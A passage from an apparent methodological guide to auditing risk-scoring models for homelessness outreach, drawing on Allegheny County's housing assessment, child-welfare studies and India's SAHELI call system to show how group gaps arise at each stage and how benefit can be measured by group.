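Because the allocation was random, the lenient reviewer's extra referrals show what would have happened to people like those the strict reviewer turned away. Teams would have found 20% of those women and 10% of those men. The strict reviewer therefore seems to require stronger alerts for women than for men. Wilde and colleagues inferred the same pattern from their two scores, but the evidence here comes from actual searches.

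The same records can test a model. An auditor takes the lenient reviewer's 400 referrals of women, whose outcomes are known, and uses the model to pick the 200 it ranks highest. If teams found 75 of those 200 women, the model did better than the strict reviewer, who found 60 with the same number of referrals. The auditor can repeat this for men and compare the gains. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *The Selective Labels Problem* for decisions such as bail, where courts learn how defendants behave only if a judge releases them.

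These comparisons depend on how the service allocates alerts. If experienced volunteers take the difficult ones, or one volunteer works only at night, the two sets of alerts are not comparable. The method also assumes that the lenient reviewer would refer everyone the strict reviewer would, which is false if one is quicker to refer young people and the other women. With only two reviewers, the difference between 20% and 10% could also reflect different mixes of weak and strong alerts for men and women. Comparing many reviewers would help separate these explanations.

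Even the lenient reviewer in this example rejected the alerts for 100 women. Nobody searched for them, so the number of women teams could have found among the 500 alerts is between 100 and 200. A service can narrow that range by sending teams to a random sample of the alerts that every reviewer rejects.

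## Following cases from score to service

Even if a charity fills in its missing outcomes and its model has equal recall for two groups, one group can still get less help, because differences can arise after the list is made. An auditor can find where the groups diverge by calculating each group's rate separately for each step.

Suppose half of the invented charity's 2,000 people in need are under 35, as are half of the 600 people in need on its list.

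| Stage | Aged 35 or over | Under 35 | Younger ÷ older |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| On the list | 300 (30% of those in need) | 300 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Referred by staff | 270 (90% of those listed) | 240 (80%) | 0.89 |
| Contacted by a team | 216 (80% of those referred) | 144 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Enrolled in a service | 108 (50% of those contacted) | 72 (50%) | 1.00 |

Multiplying a group's four rates gives its overall chance of enrolment, 10.8% for older people and 7.2% for younger people. The stage ratios multiply in the same way:

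1.00 × 0.89 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.67.

A younger person in need is two thirds as likely to enrol, and the model contributes none of that gap.

To decide what to fix first, the auditor can set one stage's rate equal across groups and recalculate enrolments. If staff had referred 90% of the younger people, 81 would have enrolled instead of 72. If teams had contacted 80% of those referred, 96 would have enrolled. The charity should therefore start by improving its searches. This calculation assumes that the extra people would resemble those already in the pipeline. If the 30 extra younger people referred were harder to find, and teams reached only 40% of them, better referral would add 6 enrolments instead of 9.

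Each rate covers only the people who got through the previous stage, so a ratio of 1 does not prove that a stage is fair. Teams may reach only the younger people most willing to accept help, and an equal enrolment rate could then hide the fact that the offer suits younger people less well. Sampling error also grows from stage to stage. With 216 and 144 people contacted, the 95% interval for the difference in enrolment rates extends about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

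Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. A ratio of 0.80 at referral and a ratio of 1.25 at contact multiply to 1, much as the balanced hiring totals at Barcelona Activa hid uneven shortlists. Auditors should therefore publish the counts for every stage, even when the final rates match.

### The records an auditor needs

This analysis requires a dated entry for each event, linked to the person's demographic data. The agency cannot do it with a database that keeps only each person's current status.

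| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Score and rank, as staff saw them | Whether people with the same place on the list had the same chance of referral |
| Model version | Whether a gap began with an update |
| Staff decision, with the reason for any override | Which groups staff move up or down, and why |
| Each contact attempt, with its date, method and result | Whether teams search equally hard for each group |
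| Each offer, and the reason for any refusal | Whether the help suits one group less well |
| Enrolment, and what followed | Whether people who enrolled received housing or other help |

An audit needs the scores as staff saw them, because a score in the database may never have reached anyone's screen. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where a technical constraint let child-protection staff see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. An auditor who assumed that everyone had seen the scores would count afternoon decisions as overrides. Staff may also see incorrect scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) describes a glitch in the scoring tool at a child abuse hotline. Recalculating those scores with corrected software would erase the evidence of what staff saw.

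*Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure planned for a housing programme in Allegheny County. A staff member tries to reach the person at the top of the list at least three times during the day, then offers the vacancy to the next person. The first person stays on the list, but someone without a working phone could lose one vacancy after another. These losses won't appear in the agency's data if it records only who filled each vacancy, so an audit also needs a record of contact attempts. Castillo and colleagues recommend storing both the score and the staff member's final decision.

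### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

The programme uses the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a model that ranks homeless people for longer-term housing. The county has a separate rental-assistance model, meant to help reach tenants before they lose their homes. In August 2020, AHA replaced the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that its creators have been withdrawing. The VI-SPDAT interview took about 45 minutes and included questions about drug use, mental health and risky behaviour.

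AHA draws on county records instead. Its first version predicted three outcomes in the next 12 months: a jail booking, an inpatient mental health stay, and four or more emergency room visits. The two health outcomes counted only care funded by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A separate model scored each outcome from 1 to 20, and the county combined these into a single score from 1 to 10.

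In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) examined whether the switch changed who received services. They used 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. About two thirds of the assessments were from before the switch. They counted clients as served if a housing provider enrolled them. Enrollment gives access to case management but does not guarantee a home.

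Under the questionnaire, Black clients averaged 7.5 on a 16-point scale and white clients 8.4. Clients with the same questionnaire score were about equally likely to enrol regardless of race, so the racial gap arose mainly at the scoring stage. Cheng and colleagues also ran AHA on the older cases and found similar averages of 6.5 for Black clients and 6.3 for white clients. After the switch to AHA, the averages were 7.1 for Black clients and 6.6 for white clients.

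If the questionnaire's scores had been the only cause, the gap in service should then have closed. It did not.

| | Black clients served | White clients served | Gap | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points | 0.82 |
| After the switch | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Both gaps are statistically significant, but the change between them is not. If every assessment were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a narrowing of 3.4 points to a widening of 4.8. The study therefore does not establish whether the switch narrowed or widened the racial gap.

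#### What the regressions add

Cheng and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of service when the others stay fixed. In outline, their first equation was

log-odds of service = *a* + *b*₁ × After + *b*₂ × Score + *b*₃ × (Score × After) + *b*₄ × Black + controls.

"After" is 1 for assessments made after the switch and 0 for earlier ones, so *b*₃ measures how much more closely service followed the AHA score once staff had it. The controls are age, gender, household details, veteran status, disability, domestic violence and chronic homelessness (long-term or repeated homelessness combined with a disability). Other terms adjust for year and season.

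With these controls, the AHA score had no clear relationship with service before the switch. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with about 35% higher odds of service, so the new score evidently changed who got help.

A second equation allowed the racial gap to differ by period and by score band. Its coefficients imply that, among clients scoring 9 or 10, Black clients had about 30% lower odds of service than white clients before the switch and almost equal odds afterwards. But the estimate is very uncertain. Compared with the change among low scorers, the odds for high-scoring Black clients relative to white clients could have fallen by as much as a third or risen almost tenfold. Cheng and colleagues rightly do not conclude that AHA reduced the disparity.

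#### The survey for people with thin records

AHA works poorly for people the county knows little about. Staff must use a short survey, called Alt-AHA, for anyone who has been in the county's data system for less than 90 days, has recently arrived in the county, has not lived there consistently or is fleeing domestic violence. They can also use it in other cases, but must record a reason. The county then ranks the client by the higher of the two scores.

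White clients had less information in their records on average, and staff gave the survey to 24.5% of them and 11.8% of Black clients. The survey score determined the ranking of 20.7% of white clients and 8.0% of Black clients. Of the clients ranked by survey score, providers enrolled 30.0% of the white clients and 15.4% of the Black clients.

These percentages correspond to about 67 of 223 white clients and 14 of 91 Black clients, although the paper's text puts the whole group at 370 instead of 314. Without these clients, the service rates after the switch are about 21.5% for white clients and 19.9% for Black clients. The gap falls from 3.8 points to 1.6, which is small enough to be chance. The survey route therefore seems to account for more than half of the gap.

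The rule that takes the higher score may be part of the explanation, because it lets the survey move a client up but never down. For clients who took the survey, the two scores were essentially uncorrelated. Two unrelated scores spread evenly from 1 to 10 average 5.5 each, but the higher of the two averages 7.15. White clients got a second score twice as often. The rule has a good purpose, since missing records can make a person in serious need look safe. Removing it might narrow the racial gap by overlooking white clients with few records.

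Black clients who took the survey also scored lower, averaging 5.1 against 6.1 for white clients. The study links assessments to enrolments but does not give separate results for referrals, failed contacts and refusals, so it cannot show what happened in between. County staff remove clients from the waiting list if they cannot reach them for an update within 45 days, unless the client is in a shelter or a street outreach programme. This rule deserves a separate check because it could disadvantage people who stay out of sight.

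#### The pandemic and other limits

The county switched from the questionnaire to AHA five months after Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order. An appendix to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* explains that the county had to change its programmes quickly to reduce the number of unhoused people, and service rates rose for both races. Without a similar county that kept the questionnaire, nobody can separate the effect of AHA from the effect of these changes. The study also leaves out families and young people, who accounted for 36% of the assessments.

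The researchers also had ties to the tool, which they disclose. Rhema Vaithianathan led AHA's development, and Chouldechova gave feedback on its methods. The county could comment on the manuscript but could not block it. These ties give little reason to doubt the main finding, since it is unfavorable to the tool.

### What the audit before launch could see

Castillo and colleagues had audited AHA for the consultancy Eticas, finishing in March 2020, before any client received a live score. They used 5,550 past assessments and concluded that the model did not discriminate against disadvantaged groups. Their conclusion is compatible with the later study because they tested the scores, which were similar for Black and white clients, while the gap found later appeared mostly among people whom the county ranked by survey.

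Their conclusion about women is harder to accept. They compared false negative rates and treated a difference as problematic only if one group's rate was more than 50% higher than the other's. The table shows some of their results for single adults, converted to recall.

| Outcome | Groups compared | False negative rates | Recall | Recall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient mental health stay | Women, men | 54%, 41% | 46%, 59% | 0.78 |
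| Frequent emergency visits | Women, men | 57%, 41% | 43%, 59% | 0.73 |
| Jail booking | Black, white | 62%, 52% | 38%, 48% | 0.79 |
| Jail booking | Veterans, non-veterans | 79%, 60% | 21%, 40% | 0.53 |

All four comparisons would fail a four-fifths test on recall, but none exceeded the auditors' 50% limit. A model that misses more than two thirds of the men in need could miss every woman in need and still stay within that limit. Castillo and colleagues described the gender gap as slight and under 10 percentage points, although their figures for single women show gaps of 13 and 16 points. They did advise the county to monitor women closely.

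In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted that even a slight disadvantage for women was a concern and said the disadvantage remained mainly for single women. It promised fairness checks at least monthly, annual rebuilds of the model and an outside evaluation. It also adopted rules that break ties in score in favour of veterans and chronically homeless people.

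### What the county has changed since

After updating AHA in November 2020, the county did not update it again until August 2025, despite the promise of annual rebuilds. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the new version. Its developers added a fourth outcome, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the next 12 months, and gave it half the weight in the final score. The score's AUC for predicting future homelessness rose from 0.54, barely better than chance (0.50), to 0.68.

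The developers also dealt with a form of selective labels. Housing may prevent the outcomes that the model predicts, so a model trained on people who received it could mistake their high risk for low risk. The developers therefore trained the new version only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people who had. For example, if four out of five people with a certain profile receive housing, the fifth can be given the weight of five people.

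The racial make-up of the top scores hardly changed, but the share of women fell, from 30% to 23% among single people with a score of 10. Among families with scores of 7 to 10, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to men's higher risk of homelessness (38%, against 26% for women) and concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources".

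The change cuts single women's share of the top scores by nearly a quarter, and the 2020 audit had singled out this group for monitoring. The risk figures also depend on the new label. Women who avoid shelters and outreach workers, as many do in England, would count as not homeless, so the real difference in risk may be smaller than 12 points. The county's report compares who gets the top scores but gives no recall by gender, so it doesn't show whether the new version misses more of the women in need.

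The survey's questions still come from an analysis of the model's original three outcomes, and its AUC for homelessness is only 0.55. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), staff should need the survey in about 5% of cases, but Cheng and colleagues found that staff used it for 18% of the single adults assessed after the switch. People with thin records therefore compete for housing on a score that carries almost no information about half of what the main model now measures.

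The county's documents are also inconsistent about race. According to the FAQ, the model does not use it, but the methodology report lists race and ethnicity among the candidate inputs. The developers considered 30 demographic inputs and kept between 25 and 29 of them in each component model. An auditor should ask for the final list of inputs.

Monitoring has improved. The county checks the distribution of scores every day, holds back unusual scores until a person reviews them, and shares data with outside researchers. Staff can also discuss a case with colleagues if the score does not match what the client told them. But daily checks on scores would not have detected the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, because it appeared in enrolment.

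### Adjusted and unadjusted gaps

Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining racial gap partly to differences in eligibility. In their data, white clients were more likely to have a recorded disability or to be chronically homeless, and Black clients were more likely to be veterans. All three affect which housing a person can get. The case for adjusting for these differences is that staff have to follow eligibility rules, so they are not discriminating when they turn away a non-veteran from a vacancy open only to veterans.

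The objection is that unequal treatment may already have shaped the records used for the adjustment. Suppose two groups have 100 clients each, and 90 people in each group have a disability. Doctors have recorded the disabilities of all 90 people in the first group but only 70 in the second. The programme serves half of the people with a recorded disability and nobody else.

| | First group | Second group |
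|---|---|---|
| Served, among all clients | 45% | 35% |
| Served, among those with a recorded disability | 50% | 50% |

The gap is 10 points before adjustment and zero after it. The table would look the same if the records were correct and only 70 people in the second group had a disability. The adjusted figure shows that staff treated people with the same file alike, but not whether the files were accurate.

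This could happen in Allegheny County. In the audit's training data, 91% of white clients and 81% of Black clients had a disability on record. Castillo and colleagues suspected that using public health insurance records to identify disability could disadvantage Black clients, but left the question for a later report. Proving chronic homelessness can be difficult too, as it was for the woman in London whom outreach workers never saw asleep.

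An adjustment can also explain a disparity without justifying it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes racial differences in decisions at the same risk score to the scoring glitch and other characteristics of the cases. This explanation means that staff did not treat similar cases differently by race, but families affected by the glitch still received worse decisions.

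The figures for clients who took the Allegheny survey show another way to misread an adjustment. Each row adds controls to those in the row above. The odds ratios and intervals come from the coefficients that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Controls | Black clients' odds of service ÷ white clients' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.79 |
| Score used for ranking | 0.54 | 0.30 to 1.00 |
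| Data quality and choice of score | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| Demographics and eligibility | 0.57 | 0.27 to 1.17 |
| Year and season | 0.52 | 0.25 to 1.09 |

After adjusting for eligibility, the gap is no longer statistically significant. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, the estimate hardly moves, and the main change is a wider confidence interval. The table is therefore weak support for their broader claim that eligibility explains part of the gap.

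In the larger group whom staff assessed only with AHA, the controls reduced the coefficient for Black clients from −0.19 to −0.16. This change is also small, but it may understate how much the controls explain, because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when an equation gains strong predictors, even ones unrelated to race.

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by publishing both kinds of figure under a fixed rule:

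1. Report the unadjusted gap first, in percentage points and with its interval.
2. Then adjust only for conditions that the programme's written rules require, such as veteran status for veterans' housing.
3. Add other controls, such as the score and data quality, in a separate row. Use the same cases in every row.
4. For each control, state who records it and how often it appears in each group's files.
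5. Say that a control accounts for a gap only if the estimate shrinks, not merely because it stops being significant.

The third step matters because controls can remove cases from the analysis. None of the 28 survey clients without a disability received a service, so the last two rows of the table exclude them. The choice of controls should also depend on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether two groups get equal help should not adjust for staff decisions or failed contacts, since these are ways a group can lose out.

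### Whether staff narrow or widen gaps

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly given some of the teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20, which they looked at after discussing each report.

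Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by arguing that the model gave too much weight to old records or did not include the latest incident. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

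These were early meetings in one county, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them. The study also did not test for racial gaps. But it reveals a problem with override logs. If staff decide before they see the score, the model may have had no influence on a decision that matches it. An agency that wants to know what the score changes should record a provisional decision before staff see the score and the final decision afterwards.

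Other studies seem to disagree about race, but they compare different things. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) examines the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment. Staff's final decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's recommendations. Staff believed that the tool scored families too high if they had long histories of contact with public services, and that these families were more often Black.

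*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, instead compares staff who had a score with staff who did not. Access to the score halved the disparities in child harm by race and other characteristics. Staff without it investigated Black children far more often than other children at the same level of risk. Both results can be true because staff and a tool together may produce smaller gaps than either alone.

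*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

An outreach service cannot assume these results apply to it, because the same correction can have opposite effects in the two settings. In child protection, staff who discount a long record of service use spare some Black families an investigation. In Allegheny County's housing programme, the survey compensates for short records, which are more common among white clients, and so helps more of them towards housing. Both corrections respond to a real weakness in the data. An outreach auditor should therefore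 count upward and downward overrides separately for each group, and follow both sets of people through to enrolment.

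## Testing whether outreach helps each group

Contacting two groups at the same rate may not benefit them equally. Suppose an agency has 100 places, and 100 people in each of two groups are at risk of homelessness. Without help, 40% of group A and 25% of group B will become homeless. Help cuts the risk to 30% in group A and 10% in group B.

| Who gets the 100 places | Homeless in group A | Homeless in group B | Total |
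|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Group A | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Group B | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If a model ranks people by risk and places group A first, outreach might prevent 10 cases of homelessness, when giving the same places to group B could have prevented 15. Recall does not measure this difference, because it counts a person in need as reached whether or not the help changed anything.

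### The largest benefit or the worst off

One argument for serving group B is that five fewer people end up homeless, and each of them matters as much as anyone in group A. The argument for serving group A is that its members face worse prospects, and a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. On that view, serving group A is better in this example if preventing a case there counts for more than 1.5 times as much as preventing one in group B. Serving group A also leaves the groups closer together, with homelessness rates of 30% in group A and 25% in group B instead of 40% and 10%. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) develops a method for allocating health calls that pursues this kind of equality in outcomes instead of the highest total benefit.

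Group A may gain little because the help does not suit its members, as when an agency offers disabled people flats they cannot enter. Ranking by benefit would then penalise them for the agency's failing, and it would be better to change the offer. Priority for the worst off justifies giving people help only if it works for them, so group A's higher risk would be no reason to give it places if the help did nothing for its members.

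Kube (2022) argues in *Data-Driven Decision-Making* that agencies should explicitly match their decision aids to the goal they choose. The two goals sometimes coincide. According to an Allegheny County policy brief on housing for shelter residents, prioritising people with short expected stays reduces homelessness less than prioritising people with long ones.

### Designs that measure benefit by group

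To measure benefit, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without help. Three designs can do this.

#### Random offers

The agency lists the eligible people in each group and draws lots to decide who gets an offer. The auditor then subtracts the homelessness rate among people with an offer from the rate among people without one. People who refuse an offer are still counted with those who received one, because dropping them would leave only willing people, who may differ from the people without an offer. The design assumes that the agency records outcomes equally well for people with and without offers, and that one person's offer does not affect another person's outcome.

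With the usual 80% power, showing that help works takes about 350 people with an offer and 350 without in group A, and about 100 of each in group B, or roughly 900 people in total. Showing that group B gains *more* takes about 2,300 people in each of these four sets, or more than 9,000 in total, because the auditor has to detect the 5-point difference between two uncertain effects.

A smaller trial could lead an agency to announce, mistakenly, that help works only for group B. With 100 people in each set, the trial would probably detect the effect in group B but would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it in group A. If group A had only 40 people, 20 with an offer and 20 without, the estimate of its effect would have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points either way.

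#### Cases on either side of the cut-off

When a charity visits its top 1,000 cases, the people ranked 990th and 1,010th are probably very similar, but only one gets a visit. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff gives an estimate of the effect of a visit without having to assign visits by lottery. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that staff do not move favoured cases above it. Overrides weaken the comparison because some people below the cutoff get visits and some above it do not.

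The estimate applies only to people near the line, so it helps in deciding whether to add places but gives no information about the people at the top. Small groups also have few members near the line. In the invented charity, the 100 cases above the line include about 24 women and the 100 below it about 30. If visits cut these women's risk from 40% to 30%, the margin of error on that 10-point drop would be about 25 points. Reaching 350 women above the line would take about 15 lists. A wider band would include more women, but the two sides would be less alike, and correcting for this usually requires an even larger sample.

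#### Chance variation in funds

Some helplines have money on one day and none on the next. Vajiac and colleagues report that Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog used this variation to compare callers in Chicago. People who called when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless over the next six months than people who called when there were none.

The comparison is sound if callers do not know when the money will arrive. It fails for a group whose caseworkers tell people when to call, since better-connected people would then call on the funded days. It also needs many callers when the outcome is rare. If help halves a 2% risk, detecting the effect in one group takes about 2,300 callers on funded days and 2,300 on unfunded ones. A group that makes ten calls a month would need decades to reach that number. The comparison also leaves out people who never call.

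### The Allegheny rental-assistance trial

Vajiac and colleagues planned a trial for the county's rental-assistance model. The county would draw up one list of candidates with the model and another with its existing process, then give assistance to randomly chosen people on each. Comparing the people without assistance across the two lists would show which list had people at higher risk. Comparing people with and without assistance within each list would show how much the assistance helped.

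The difficulty is that some people who had applied for help, and would otherwise have received it, would get nothing. Vajiac and colleagues therefore suggested using people who called the helpline when funds had run out or the waiting list was full. This avoids interfering with the existing process, but these callers are the wrong people for testing the model, because most of those helped through the helpline had never been homeless, while the model mainly finds people who had. They warn that the effect may differ between the two groups.

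A trial among people on the model's list could detect a large effect of assistance fairly quickly. About 20% of them become homeless within a year, and if assistance halved that, 400 people would be enough. Detecting a difference between groups would take a much larger trial. If assistance cut the risk by 10 percentage points for one group and 5 for another of the same size, the county would need about 6,700 people to detect the difference. At 30 new names a week, recruitment would take more than four years.

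Allegheny County signed a three-year contract for targeted rental assistance in February 2023, according to its *Award Details*, and the trial reportedly began in early 2025. No results appear to be public. An undated Data-Smart City Solutions article describes a pilot in which many recipients were still housed, according to Katy Collins, the department's chief analytics officer. This is weak evidence of benefit, because most people on the model's list would not have used homelessness services within the year anyway.

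Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit also uses a model to choose whom to contact. California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* compares 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 who were referred but did not enrol. After adjustment for recorded differences, enrolment was associated with 71% less use of street outreach or interim housing over 18 months. But as LAist reports, people who were more likely to enrol already had a lower risk of psychiatric and criminal justice problems. If this selection is stronger in one group than another, enrolment can appear to help one group more even when it helps both equally.

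A randomised trial of the Los Angeles programme should finish in 2027. According to NACo, the association of US counties, the county also randomises the amount of aid. A single person, for example, receives either $4,000 or $6,000. Every participant gets help, but the comparison measures only the effect of the extra $2,000.

### SAHELI and calls to mothers in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. About 22% of recipients drop out within three months. Health workers can call only a few hundred women a week to encourage them to keep listening. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI chose which women to call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that SAHELI served more than 350,000 mothers.

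SAHELI ranks women by how much a call is likely to improve their engagement, not by their risk of dropping out. It counts a woman as engaged if she listens to at least one message in a week for more than 30 seconds. A model predicts her chance of being engaged the next week, with and without a call. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 70%. The second woman would tend to rank higher because she gains more, even though the first is more likely to drop out. The actual score, called a Whittle index, also accounts for later weeks.

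The model bases its predictions on age, education, income and whether the woman owns her phone. It could therefore learn that calls do little for women who share a phone, and give them fewer calls, so results by group are important.

The overall results are encouraging. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 women, SAHELI's calls prevented 32% of the fall in engagement that occurred without calls. Calling women in rotation prevented 5%, which could be due to chance. In a later trial with 9,000 women, a version trained directly on the quality of its call lists prevented 31%, compared with 10% for the older version.

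*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the calls changed health behaviour. The researchers randomly split 34,453 women in half and used SAHELI to choose women from both halves, but health workers called only those chosen from one half. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the surveyed women who had been called were taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4% of those chosen but not called. More of the called women also answered with a birth weight of at least 2.5 kg, which the survey scored as correct.

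This evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey had 23 questions, so about one would be expected to pass the 5% significance test by chance, and only these two did. A third result that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight, on iron tablets, had a p-value of 0.098. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which they attribute to its already high listening. The survey also excluded women who had not answered the health worker's call, about 23% of those selected, but could not exclude the equivalent women from the comparison group. Interviewing only women who answered the survey call corrects just part of this imbalance.

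Neither Verma and colleagues nor Dasgupta and colleagues report benefits separately by education, income or phone ownership. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) describes an earlier survey that covered only women with little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own, so it could not show whether these women gained less than others. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, but its researchers chose education and income as markers of disadvantage for fairness tests, according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022).

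ARMMAN could fill much of this gap with data it already has, because its phone system records listening for all the women in the trial, including nearly 4,500 selected in each arm. The health survey is less useful here because it reached only about 1,550 women. If they were split in half by education, the difference in the calcium effect between the halves could be measured only to within about 9 points, which is more than the whole 6-point effect. The same analysis isn't possible for Kilkari, a larger Indian programme of recorded calls, because *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) had no demographic data.

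### Measured effects in Santa Clara County

In *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?*, Phillips and Sullivan (2023) report results by group for a programme in Santa Clara County, California, that randomly offered financial help to people at imminent risk of homelessness. The offer, worth nearly $2,000 on average, reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%. The effects were larger for people who had been homeless before and for people without children.

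This seems to contradict the view of Erin Dalton, from Allegheny County, that money alone helps families with children more than people at the highest risk. The two may be measuring different things, since if most families would have kept their homes anyway, they would do well after receiving money even though it changed little. Dalton could still be right about people in a mental health crisis, because the 20% risk on Allegheny's list is far above the 4.1% in Santa Clara. At least at risk levels like Santa Clara's, giving priority to people who have been homeless before appears to reach those who both need help more and benefit more from it.

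### Who loses when services follow predicted benefit

*Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) simulated assigning homelessness services by predicted benefit. The records covered 10,043 households in a US metropolitan area. These households had received emergency shelter, transitional housing, short-term rent support or help to avoid losing their home (prevention).

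Their model estimated *p*ᵢⱼ, the probability that household *i* would seek help again within two years if it received service *j*. For each week, software assigned households to services so that the sum of these probabilities was as low as possible. Every household had to get one service, and no service could receive more households than it actually did that week.

The predicted number of returning households fell 8.5%, from 2,855 to 2,611. Kube and colleagues give 5.57% because they compare the new prediction with the 2,765 households that actually returned. About 35% of households moved to a service with a lower predicted risk, 44% kept the same service and 21% moved to one with a higher predicted risk.

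| Household | Predicted risk fell | Predicted risk rose |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless on entry | 80% | 10% |
| Renting without a subsidy | 4% | 34% |
| Owning a home without a subsidy | 3% | 43% |
| Headed by a man | 43% | 20% |
| Headed by a woman | 31% | 22% |

The households that lost out had higher incomes and more children than those that gained, averaging 1.4 children against 0.5. Much of the gain came from giving prevention places to people in greater difficulty, while some households that had received prevention went to shelters instead. Ranking by benefit therefore favoured needier households here, but left families who still had homes worse off. Kube and colleagues do not break down the gains and losses by race, although 83% of household heads in their full dataset were African American.

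They also tried a rule that no household's predicted risk could rise by more than 5 percentage points. This kept most of the gain, with 2,644 predicted returns, and reduced the share of losers to 17%. But the rule's baseline is the old assignment, so it protects whatever advantages that assignment gave.

All these gains are predictions based on caseworkers' past choices, and they are sensitive to the data and method. An earlier version, *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), predicted a 27% reduction, with about as many households worse off as better off. The later version used more households and ruled out prevention for ineligible ones. An agency should test such an assignment in a trial before relying on it.

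### Recording refusals and harms

Outreach can also make people worse off, so an audit should compare harms by group alongside benefits.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the person declined this offer or all future contact, and any reason they volunteer |
| Unwanted contact | Complaints, requests to stop, and whether the person moved away after a visit |
| Police or immigration involvement | Whether officers were present, who asked for or received the person's data, and any enforcement the person reports afterwards |
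| Loss of trust | Whether the person stops using services they used before |

Teams should not ask about immigration status to complete these records, because asking can frighten people and put them at risk if they answer. An independent organisation can instead interview a sample that includes people who refused outreach. People who fear the agency are unlikely to complain to it, so a group with few complaints may still have suffered many harms.

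The way a model finds people can itself cause distrust. In Los Angeles, the risk scores draw on health, arrest and probation records, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Researchers send the county an anonymised list, and the county looks up names and contact details. A person who never asked for help may learn from a phone call that officials have combined these records. Staff should record when someone asks how the agency found them, and whether that person then ends the contact. Agencies can also limit contact in advance, as ARMMAN did by allowing SAHELI only one call per woman.

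Outreach that makes people distrust an agency can look successful if they avoid shelters as a result. Suppose 20 of 100 people without an offer use a shelter, compared with 15 of 100 with one. If five others with an offer slept in cars because they no longer trusted the agency, the offer prevented no homelessness, even though shelter records suggest it prevented five cases. Auditors should therefore ask a sample of people with and without offers where they slept, and compare the answers with the shelter records for each demographic group.

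## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting it

A correction helps only if it deals with the cause of the gap. If nobody reports women who sleep rough, raising women's scores will not add those women to the list. Ranking people higher will only lead to another failed search if teams look for them at the wrong hours. Auditors can check for seven causes, in the order that cases pass through the system.

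| Where to look | Sign of a problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the system | An independent count finds many more of the group than the caseload contains | New referral routes, looser entry rules |
| Data quality | The group's files are shorter or more often incomplete | Better records, or a separate assessment for people with thin files |
| Label | The gap changes when the audit uses another outcome | A label closer to need |
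| Predictors | The model finds more of the group's people in need when it has variables chosen for that group | New variables, or a separate model |
| Cut-off | The scores are accurate, but the group's people in need cluster just below the line | Group-specific cut-offs, reserved places or more capacity |
| Staff decisions | Staff refer people with the same rank at different rates | Written reasons for overrides, second reviews |
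| Contact | Teams reach fewer of the group's referred people | Other hours, places or methods of contact |

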